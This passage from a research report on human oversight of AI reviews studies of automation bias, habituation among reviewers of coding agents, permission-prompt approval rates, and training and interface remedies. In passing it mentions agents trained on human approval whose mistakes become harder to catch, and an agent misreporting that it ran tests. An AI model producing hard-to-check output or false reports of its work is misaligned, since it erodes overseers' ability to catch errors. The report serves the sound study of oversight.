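The checklist probably contributed to the false confidence by repeating the agent's mistakes. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's record, so when the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick. This is similar to the stuck level indicators in the reactor study. A list of requirements could help people choose what to check, the step where most of the coding reviews failed, but a tick based on the agent's record gives them a reason to skip the check. The same list is worth testing without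 ticks, or with ticks that come from an independent check. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also suggest adding prompts that force people to think before they accept an answer.

The checklist also couldn't show everything that mattered. Participants often checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. One complained that they could check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly. Rearranging the agent's record wouldn't fix that, because the record doesn't contain the pages the agent never opened.

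The experiment may understate how much displays matter in ordinary use. Participants could browse the web, and many did the task themselves, which works equally well with either display. Several said they wouldn't do that in everyday life, where they would then depend more on the display, including its wrong ticks.

### When overseers can't see their effect

These experiments lasted about an hour. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with exercises. Each week, every tutor read at least five anonymised conversations and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

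The tutors found the job repetitive and didn't know whether their feedback did any good. Practice alone didn't help much, as only one tutor's answers showed a growing sense of mastery between the fifth and ninth weeks. The researchers studied the quality of the work, not how many errors the tutors caught, but bored or discouraged overseers are likely to stop looking closely, and a one-hour experiment can't show that.

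In the ninth week, the researchers made six changes:

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to read | Tutors valued the control and found the work more interesting |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It created a sense of community |
| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Tutors found them useful but wanted them more often |
| A button to save a conversation for later | Tutors had little need for it, though one used it to bring cases to colleagues |
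| Messages to students | Some tutors liked being able to correct a problem directly, but students couldn't reply |
| A revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' feedback | Tutors saw that their work could have an effect, but it happened only once |

Afterwards, the sense of mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. They had used the new interface for only about three weeks. All six changes were introduced at the same time, so it isn't clear which ones helped.

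The tutors were still unsure whether their work mattered. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before letting it change what students saw, so the feedback changed the assistant only once in three months. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the tutors had very little causal power, and a better interface could not have given them more.

Nobody had decided exactly how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that they had criticised something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can show tutors where they disagree and help them discuss it, but someone responsible for the course has to set the standard. Until then, as with a vague moderation policy, tutors can't learn from training which of two contradictory comments was right.

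### Why approval rates don't measure accuracy

Much larger datasets show how reviewers' behaviour changes as they get used to agents. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. They divided each person's reviews, in order, into ten equal stages. Between the first and last stages, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

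Yu and colleagues think that reviewers were becoming less careful. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't getting more lenient about everything, and the agents' submissions didn't get smaller. But all four main agents received updates that year, and the researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code improved. If it did, reviewers would have approved more of it and found less to comment on.

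An invented example shows how little an approval rate reveals. A reviewer sees 100 changes, of which 20 are faulty. She catches 12 of the faults and wrongly rejects 8 of the 80 sound changes, so she approves 80 in all. A few months later, she approves 85 out of 100. Two quite different things could have happened:

| | Faulty changes | Faults caught | Sound changes rejected | Approved | Hit rate |
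|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 12 | 8 | 80 | 60% |
| Later, if the agent improved | 10 | 6 | 9 | 85 | 60% |
| Later, if the reviewer got worse | 20 | 7 | 8 | 85 | 35% |

Her false-alarm rate is 10% in every row. Someone who saw only the approvals couldn't tell whether she was catching as many faults as before or was now missing two-thirds of them.

The same ambiguity affects Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

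Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but people who no longer approve each action have few other ways to intervene, so they could interrupt more even while paying less attention. Interruptions also don't always involve mistakes. About 32% supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from the rest at the start.

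Approval prompts have a similar problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to act. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect overseer would approve 99.9% of them, so 97% could mean excessive caution, careless clicking or both.

Measuring reviewers' accuracy requires knowing which requests are dangerous, so Anthropic commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

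The company used these results to justify replacing most of the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in a low figure. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't damage anything of their own. And because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the beginning. But even at the early rate, five out of six people approved a command that was supposed to be obviously dangerous.

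The type of question seems to matter too. The users who rejected 3% of permission requests rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work. Many of those rejections were probably about preferences, and a plan can't reveal a mistake that the agent makes later. But plans come up less often and describe something the user cares about, so people may be more willing to read them than repeated requests to run commands.

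## Does training or interface design do more against automation bias?

The experiments that are easiest to compare favour training over interface design, but only training in which people practise with a machine that fails. Such practice prevented most of the errors that people made by following wrong advice, while an interface that made people think before accepting an answer prevented about a quarter. Warning people that the machine can be wrong leaves most of the problem in place, and practice seems to protect people only against the kind of failure they have met.

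### Warnings and courses

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which means checking a machine too little. They concluded that both experts and novices are vulnerable and that instruction alone doesn't solve the problem. Complacency arose when people had other tasks competing for their attention. This helps explain why instruction isn't enough, since even someone who knows the machine can be wrong has to take time from another task to check it.

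Experts may be less vulnerable to automation bias, as they were among the radiologists given wrong AI scores. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, more senior residents were much better at resisting wrong estimates of breast cancer risk, with an odds ratio of 0.09. If junior residents went wrong half the time, senior residents would go wrong about 8% of the time at that ratio. The sample is too small to make the exact figure reliable. Seniority here also reflects domain skill, which a short course on AI can't teach.

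*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken such a course. The 20-hour course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice.

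| | Sound advice on all six cases | Faulty advice on three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages understate the harm, because half of the cases in the faulty group came with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on cases with sound advice, physicians in the faulty group got the leading diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with faulty advice, a fall of 29 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the fall was probably larger among those who did, perhaps 40 points.

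Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much the course helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. But automation bias was clearly still a large problem after 20 hours of instruction. *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns that fluent, assured language may make people trust a generative model more than its output deserves, though the studies it reviewed hadn't tested this directly.

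### Practising with a machine that fails

A research group in Berlin has run several experiments in which engineering students look after a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. Students can check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs, each of which shows a reading for ten seconds. They also have two side tasks, which leave less time for checking.

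In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey warned all 24 of their students that a diagnostic aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults in training. In the main session, it worked correctly for nine faults and then failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the tenth fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed alarms.

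When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned from the aid's earlier failure what the second group had learned in practice. Learning this way is fine in a simulation, but in a real spacecraft the first failure might be fatal.

For the final fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of students followed it. Practice with missed alarms made no difference to this error. It had taught students to distrust the alarm but not the diagnosis, though both came from the same aid. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm.

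Similarly, practice at catching a coding agent's bad code might not make an overseer doubt the agent's report that it ran the tests.

Practice that matches the failure can reduce errors as well as increase checking. In an experiment reported in *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an aid gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the main session. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure followed the final wrong diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had (5%), a difference of 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 29).

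The early failure had only a small effect on how much students checked. Those who had experienced it looked at 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and the others looked at 92%. This gap seems too small to explain a fourfold difference in errors, so the early failure may also have made students pay more attention to what they looked at.

Attention matters because people can check everything and still miss the problem. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that could have exposed it, but four of them seemed not to have taken in what they saw. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish this "looking-but-not-seeing" effect from incomplete checking and from seeing the contradiction but trusting the aid anyway. Software that records whether an overseer opened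 the evidence would detect only incomplete checking.

Domain skill may explain why 74% of students followed the wrong diagnosis in the earlier experiment, compared with only 20% of those with no earlier experience of a failure in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues. Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand. Their students also checked far more of the relevant readings than those in the earlier experiment, who looked at about 60%. The experiments differed in other ways, including the version of the software, so domain skill is only a plausible guess at the cause.

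### Making people think before they accept

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, changed the interface instead. They tested "cognitive forcing", a term from medicine for steps, such as checklists and pauses, that interrupt quick judgement during a decision. For each pictured meal, their 199 participants, recruited online, had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended replacements with explanations, but it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals.

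The researchers tried three forcing designs. One made people give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and then let them change it. Another showed the AI's suggestion only after a 30-second wait. The third showed it only if the person clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion and the reasons for it immediately, with or without a confidence figure, or worked without AI.

The bottom row of the table isn't in the paper but follows roughly from the other averages:

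| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Accuracy fell by 41 points when people immediately saw a wrong suggestion from the AI, and forcing recovered 19 of those points. But people with forcing also seem to have rejected more good advice. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a loss of about 5 points on good advice left overall accuracy practically the same as without forcing. Forcing is therefore most useful when following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

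The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, but with about 44 people using each, real differences could have gone undetected. Asking people to answer before they see the AI's recommendation has some independent support, since Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made better decisions that way.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale against 2.64 when they saw the suggestion immediately. They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system often, but neither difference was statistically significant. More worryingly, people who liked or trusted their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose the interface its users preferred could easily choose one that made them worse overseers.

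The benefit also depended on personality. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both halves of the group find the right ingredient to replace, raising accuracy from 8% to 29% for people who enjoyed effort and from 9% to 26% for the rest. But the full task also required choosing the best replacement, which was harder. On the full task, people who enjoyed effort improved from 2% to 11%, while the others did not improve significantly.

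### Explanations, confidence figures and recommendations

Explanations are a popular remedy for automation bias, but their results are weak. They are supposed to help people spot bad reasoning, but evaluating each one takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is, and that just seeing an explanation can improve this impression. In their study, participants saw an explanation with every suggestion, but when the AI was wrong, they still did far worse than people working without it.

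Newer evidence from medicine is similar. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, found that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, also from 2026, describes a randomised experiment in which a systematically biased model made clinicians less accurate, and explanations didn't fully restore their accuracy. Showing people quotations from sources without the AI's reasoning or verdict may work better, since raters did best with that design in the fact-checking experiment described earlier.

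Showing overseers the AI's confidence hasn't helped much either. In the meals experiment, adding a confidence figure when the AI was unsure made no significant difference. Such a figure can help only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Even then, the overseer has to act on the warning without being shown where the mistake is.

Designers could also limit how much the aid does. Manzey and colleagues compared three versions of the Berlin aid in a study of 56 students, some of whom worked without an aid. One version only named the fault, another also listed the steps for repairing it, and the third carried out those steps once the student agreed. Automation bias didn't depend on the version, although the researchers had expected more of it with the versions that did more.

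Other experiments had different results. Manzey and colleagues cite work by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft, in which wrong information did more harm when the aid also recommended what to do. Rovira and colleagues found a similar pattern in military decisions. More generally, according to undated NASA slides, the more a machine does, the more it helps when it works and the worse people cope when it fails. The slides also include the claim that transparent displays can reduce the harm without losing the benefit, but the mixed results from Halden's reactor simulators give reason to doubt this.

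### Changing what people expect or what they have to do

The remedies work in different ways. If a check reliably finds any fault, it is worth making when:

p × L > k

Checking an output is worthwhile when pL > k, where p is the overseer's estimate of the chance that the output is wrong, L is the loss from accepting a wrong output, and k is the effort of checking. Suppose a check takes one minute and a wrong output takes 100 minutes to repair. Checking is then worthwhile if more than 1% of outputs are wrong. An overseer who thinks the figure is 0.1% won't bother, but experiencing a failure during practice can change their mind by raising p.

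Cognitive forcing can work without changing p, because it makes the overseer spend some of the effort whatever they believe. Someone who has already worked out an answer can then compare it with the AI's with little extra effort. Other interface changes reduce k, for example by placing the relevant readings beside the diagnosis. Reducing k could matter a lot, because *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

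Raising p mostly changes the criterion (c). Working out an answer can also improve sensitivity (d′), because it gives the overseer something to compare the output with. The averages from the meals experiment fit this. With forcing, people rejected 52% of wrong advice, up from 36%, and 33% of right advice, up from about 28%. That means d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, while c fell from about 0.5 to 0.2. People became more sceptical and slightly better at telling good advice from bad, though a d′ of 0.5 is still poor.

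Training and interface design both depend on the overseer's domain skill. An overseer who can't diagnose a fault gains little from training to suspect one, or from an interface that makes them guess before seeing the AI's answer.

Forcing and the early wrong diagnosis each reduced the share of decisions that followed wrong advice by about 16 percentage points. The early wrong diagnosis cut it from 20% to 5%, more than three-quarters of the errors, while forcing cut it from 64% to 48%, a quarter of them. But the Berlin students had spent hours learning their task and could get the evidence to expose a wrong diagnosis with a few clicks. The people judging meals had about 15 minutes and were right less than half the time without AI. Forcing might work much better for people who know the task.

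Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which forcing steps improved diagnosis more than teaching clinicians to recognise common errors in reasoning. These studies and the Berlin results suggest that an organisation with an hour for training should use it for practice with realistic failures instead of a lecture on automation bias. If it can't provide that practice, changing the interface is probably the better choice.

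### After weeks of correct answers

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether either remedy still works after weeks of mostly correct outputs. In the Berlin experiment, students who had seen the aid fail early were still checking more than those who hadn't after two hours and 20 correct diagnoses. Their trust in the aid recovered slowly but never reached the other students' level. Reichenbach and colleagues found that failures affected trust and checking more strongly than correct diagnoses did.

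Twenty diagnoses is not many, though. One failure in 20 outputs is a 5% rate, which easily justifies checking in the example above. If no more failures follow, the observed rate falls to 1% after 100 outputs, and checking no longer seems worth a minute each time. Someone reviewing an AI system's work could reach that point within a day. If the system really is that reliable, checking less may be sensible, unless its rare mistakes are much more serious than usual.

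The effect can also fade much sooner, as it seemed to among the coders who became careless after one correct task. The earlier failure had set off an automatic check, so they may have learned little from it about faults that pass every check. That would fit the Berlin finding that people learn to distrust the particular function that failed.

Cognitive forcing might last longer because it doesn't rely on the overseer remembering a failure. But people can learn to get through a forced step without thinking. Claude Code's permission prompts already make users respond before the agent acts, and testers who had seen many prompts still approved almost every dangerous command. A prompt that needs only a click is a weak form of forcing. Asking for an independent answer demands more, but a tired overseer can still type the first thing that comes to mind, or spend a forced 30-second wait looking at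 a phone. Those waits would also take 100 minutes for someone reviewing 200 outputs a day, so an employer might soon remove them.

None of these experiments varied both training and the interface. The sepsis review recommends combining the two, with clinicians making their own assessment before seeing the AI's, practicing on simulations that include wrong AI advice, and pausing when the advice conflicts with the patient's condition. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for medical students that combined a lecture on AI's limits with a purpose-built chatbot application. Such combinations may work well, but testing them only as a whole wouldn't show which parts were worth keeping.

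Training and interface design might partly replace each other, since an overseer who already expects failures has less need of an interface that makes them check. They might also reinforce each other, since practice could teach people what a failure looks like and so help them spot one when the interface makes them check. To find out, researchers could give half of the overseers practice with failures, give half of each group an interface that makes them check, and plant a wrong answer after several weeks of correct ones.

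## How should overseers be trained and kept in practice?

Practising with a machine that fails can teach people to doubt it, but overseers also have to recognise what is wrong, often in outputs unlike any they have seen. Experience doesn't always teach this, because although people in some jobs get much better over the years, people in others mostly get more confident.

### When practice produces skill

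Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how expert judgement goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose judgement was impressively good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein tried to reconcile these findings. They concluded that people develop real skill only when their work contains reliable cues to what will happen and they have a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

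Nurses who care for premature babies meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, and they soon learned from how the baby fared whether they were right. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it. A lucky stock picker can still feel skilled, and Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

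People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling these patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands in between, so he infected them and his hunches appeared to be correct.

Someone who reviews code from an AI agent has reliable cues to learn. For example, billing code that ignores refunds will produce wrong bills whichever model wrote it. But reviewers get little feedback on the faults they miss. Suppose a reviewer sees 40 outputs a day, 2% of them are faulty, and she catches 60% of the faults. In 60 working days she'll see 2,400 outputs and 48 faults, and miss about 19. If a quarter of those misses come to light and someone tells her, she'll hear about five mistakes in three months. She'll also think she is much better than she is, because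 she'll have caught 29 of the 34 faults she knows about, or 85%.

If the developer replaces the model after those three months, part of what she learned will be out of date. Her knowledge of billing will still be useful, but she may have noticed that the old model's guesses tended to sound hesitant, and the new model's may not. Her employer could make things worse by treating everything she approved as correct. For instance, if it used what she approved as teaching material, it would present the errors she missed to her as right answers.

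Skill in one part of a job may not extend to the rest. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise. Auditors, one of their examples, can be good at judging figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Code reviewers may have similarly uneven skills.

Some AI outputs also don't meet the first condition. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's finding that experts were no better than ordinary newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. Training is unlikely to make anyone good at judging whether an AI system's ten-year forecast is right, though it could help them check the sources and the arithmetic.

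### What airport screeners learned in nine hours

Airport screeners have a similar problem with feedback. They have a few seconds to decide whether an X-ray image of a bag shows a threat, and real bombs are so rare that screeners learn almost nothing about detecting them from ordinary work. Training software can show them X-ray images of bags with bombs and tell them whether they judged each image correctly.

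Schwaninger and Hofer (2004), in *Evaluation of CBT for increasing threat detection performance in X-ray screening*, tested a program called X-Ray Tutor on 72 screeners who had never had computer-based training. The program showed them bags with and without homemade bombs, each for up to eight seconds. Screeners judged whether the bag was safe and immediately learned whether they were right. They could then open a photograph of the bomb and a labelled X-ray. Each bomb first appeared in an easy bag, and the program moved it to more difficult ones as the screener improved. Sessions lasted 20 minutes, and the average screener completed 28 over six months, or a little over nine hours.

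The tests used only bombs that the screeners hadn't seen before, in the most difficult bags. Four groups of screeners worked through the same sets of bombs in different orders, so an unusually easy test couldn't explain the results. Average sensitivity (d′) rose by 71%. For a screener with a d′ of 1.5 and a false-alarm rate of 10%, that increase would raise the hit rate from 59% to 90% with no more false alarms. Screeners had already improved significantly by the second test, after about six sessions on average.

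This study had no untrained group, so some of the gain could have come from familiarity with the tests. The same research group later compared X-Ray Tutor with two rival programs at two European airports, with 372 screeners who trained for about 20 minutes a week. After six months, the X-Ray Tutor groups had improved a lot, while one rival program had produced no improvement and the other only a little, so familiarity with the test can't explain most of the gain.

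These results also show that hours of training are a poor measure of its value. X-Ray Tutor had more images, showed objects from more angles and adapted to each person, but the comparison couldn't show which of these mattered. The researchers had logs of training time only for their own program and relied on reports from the airports' security companies and the authorities for the other groups.

At the start, screeners found bombs much harder to detect than guns, but after six months with X-Ray Tutor they detected both about equally well. Bomb detection may have improved so much because screeners never see bombs at work, whereas they do see things like toy guns. Training also helped them detect objects that weren't in the program but looked similar to ones that were. It is less clear whether training would help with a new design, since every bomb in these experiments had the same basic parts.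 Similarly, practice on programs that ignore refunds might help code reviewers spot one that ignores discounts, but it may do little to help them find entirely different kinds of faults.

About half the test images contained a threat, so the tests measured how well screeners could recognise one, not how alert they would be after months of harmless bags. The researchers also had a stake in the program. Schwaninger's name is on CASRA's newsletter *Science & Security* (2013), and CASRA's *News & Newsletter* describes X-Ray Tutor as part of CASRA's own range. The results are strong enough that some bias would probably not overturn them, but an independent replication would be more useful than another study by the same group.

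Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger (2006) argue in *Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening Using the X-Ray ORT* that training only partly improves a screener's ability to cope with cluttered bags, overlapping objects and odd angles. They therefore recommend testing these abilities before hiring. An employer of AI overseers might likewise gain as much from choosing people well as from training them.

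### Do skills fade when a machine does the work?

Airline pilots have faced this question for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 working pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience, but only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) turned off.

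The pilots had kept most of their manual flying skill. When they flew an approach with both systems off, one of the 16 strayed too far sideways from the landing path and two went too far above or below it. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that computers usually handle, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

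Performance on these thinking tasks was related to how much pilots let their minds wander while the automation was on. When asked what they were thinking about, pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time in fully manual flight. Pilots who follow what the computer is doing may therefore keep more of their skill. But the researchers tested only 16 pilots, once each. They had no earlier results for comparison, so they inferred from weak skills that the skills had declined.

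If this applies to AI, a programmer who oversees agents will probably still be able to write a line of code after a year, but is more likely to lose the ability to work out what might go wrong with a program. Most reviews in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues failed at that step.

The best-known evidence from AI itself comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. After that, the AI was on some days and off on others. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

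| Colonoscopies | Number | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

After AI was introduced, the share of patients in whom the doctors found adenomas without it fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. AI seemed to help, but doctors using it still found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it before its introduction. That difference wasn't statistically significant.

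One explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and paid less attention, and that the AI made up for only part of the loss. The other is that the patients or working conditions had changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose by almost three-quarters. The study had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so it is unclear whether they were rushing. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed.

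The doctors had an average of 27 years' experience, so they seem more likely to have changed their habits in three months than to have lost much of their ability. For example, they may have started waiting for the AI's marker instead of searching the whole image. Doctors might be able to reverse a bad habit much more quickly than they could rebuild a lost skill.

In a published reply to critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating, not definitive. In one of the critical letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may reasonably practise one task less and put their attention into others. In their view, this becomes unsafe when a hospital doesn't preserve the skills it will need if the AI is absent or wrong.

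Another study found no decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial, describes three years of data from Okumura and colleagues on more than 4,700 colonoscopies. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better, even when they worked without AI. Weaker doctors got neither better nor worse. The study covered a single centre and its team included developers of the AI, but it followed doctors for much longer than the Polish study. If both results are right, the effect of AI on skill may depend on people's initial skill and how they use the AI.

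The evidence is still thin. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, that directly measured deskilling among clinicians. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* also notes a shortage of evidence, although Europe's main endoscopy society has already published a curriculum for using AI safely.

### Does oversight wear away the overseer?

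*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the broadest argument about skill loss, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more material than their users can review, so users fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. Users also lose practice, as Bainbridge's plant operators did. As a result, they get worse at catching mistakes while the agents get harder to oversee.

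They add that training could make this worse, because developers often train models on signs of user approval. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could produce agents whose plans are easier to skim and harder to check, which would make users still less careful.

Experiments clearly show that people follow wrong advice, and Wen and colleagues showed that training a model on human approval can make its mistakes harder to catch. The evidence for lasting damage to overseers is much weaker. Mitchell and colleagues raise the full feedback loop as a possibility but don't demonstrate it. They collected no new data, and rely partly on developers' own accounts of struggling to stay engaged and on early evidence that people who write essays with a language model have less connectivity between parts of the brain. Lower connectivity could just mean that people were making less effort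 at the time, and it doesn't show that they had become worse at finding errors.

A direct test would follow two similar groups of programmers for six months, one overseeing agents and one writing most of its own code. Both would review code with the same kinds of planted faults at the start and at the end. If the first group's sensitivity to faults fell relative to the second's, the claim that overseeing agents erodes this skill would have solid support.

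The claim also seems too general. The results for pilots suggest that the danger comes from watching passively, and the strong doctors in Okumura's study improved with AI. A reviewer practises the skill she needs when she predicts what the code should do, tests it and finds out whether she was right, but not when she just clicks "approve" 200 times a day.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they arise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The second point is fairly convincing, because adaptation needs feedback as well as time, and overseers get very little feedback.

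### A training programme

These findings suggest a programme with five parts. Most of the evidence comes from other fields, so the table separates what researchers have observed from guesses about AI oversight.

| Part | Main evidence | What is extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the work before overseeing an AI that does it | Very experienced mammogram readers resisted wrong AI advice better than beginners | That this holds for reviewing agents, where the evidence is a few programmers' self-ratings |
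| Practise on a large bank of real faults | X-ray screeners improved on bombs they had never seen | That it works for code and text as well as images |
| Get prompt feedback on misses | Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skill; coders did better after seeing their first results | That regular feedback keeps working over months |
| Do some work without AI | Pilots' weak navigation skills; the disputed fall in colonoscopy | That unaided work preserves oversight skill, and how much is enough |
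| Retrain when the model changes | Students in the Berlin experiments distrusted only the function they had seen fail | How often to retrain, and on what |

**Domain skill.** Trainee overseers should be able to find faults in ordinary human work before they review an AI's. Mitchell and colleagues worry that people who learn a task with AI may never acquire the basic skills, so it seems sensible for trainees to do much of their early work by hand. This is slow, and an employer that needs overseers quickly would do better to hire people who already have the skill than to give beginners a short course on AI.

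**Practice on real failures.** A software company could collect faults from past incidents, rejected changes and code that passed its tests but failed later. Reviewers would judge one example at a time, see the answer and move on to harder ones. The collection should include plenty of sound code, or reviewers will learn to reject everything. Twenty minutes of practice a week, which was enough for the screeners, is less than 1% of a 40-hour week. But reviewing code takes much longer than checking an X-ray, so reviewers would see far fewer examples in that time, and the company might need to cut long changes down to the relevant part.

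The company also has to find out which cues to teach. Kahneman and Klein describe how researchers did this with the nurses who could spot infections early. When asked directly, the nurses couldn't explain how they knew, but when the researchers asked about particular babies, they uncovered a range of cues. Some weren't yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital, then developed a course to teach those cues. A company could ask its best reviewers about the last few faults they caught and what made them look.

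Reviewers can learn what they missed if a second person rechecks the work they approved, but this takes a lot of time when faults are rare. In the earlier example, only about 0.8% of the outputs that the reviewer approves are faulty, so a colleague would have to recheck about 125 of them to find one miss. It would be more efficient to recheck the riskiest outputs, or to add known faults to the reviewer's normal work, as airports do when they insert images of fake threats into X-rays of real bags.

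**Work without AI.** Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the AI switched off, and Mitchell and colleagues propose something similar. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, flight crews keep up their manual skills by occasionally turning off automated systems and by closely monitoring what those systems do. For programmers, half a day every two weeks, or 5% of their working time, seems a reasonable start, though no study supports that amount. They should spend it on the parts of their work that require the most thought, such as deciding how a program should handle unusual cases, because the pilots' results suggest that these skills need the most practice.

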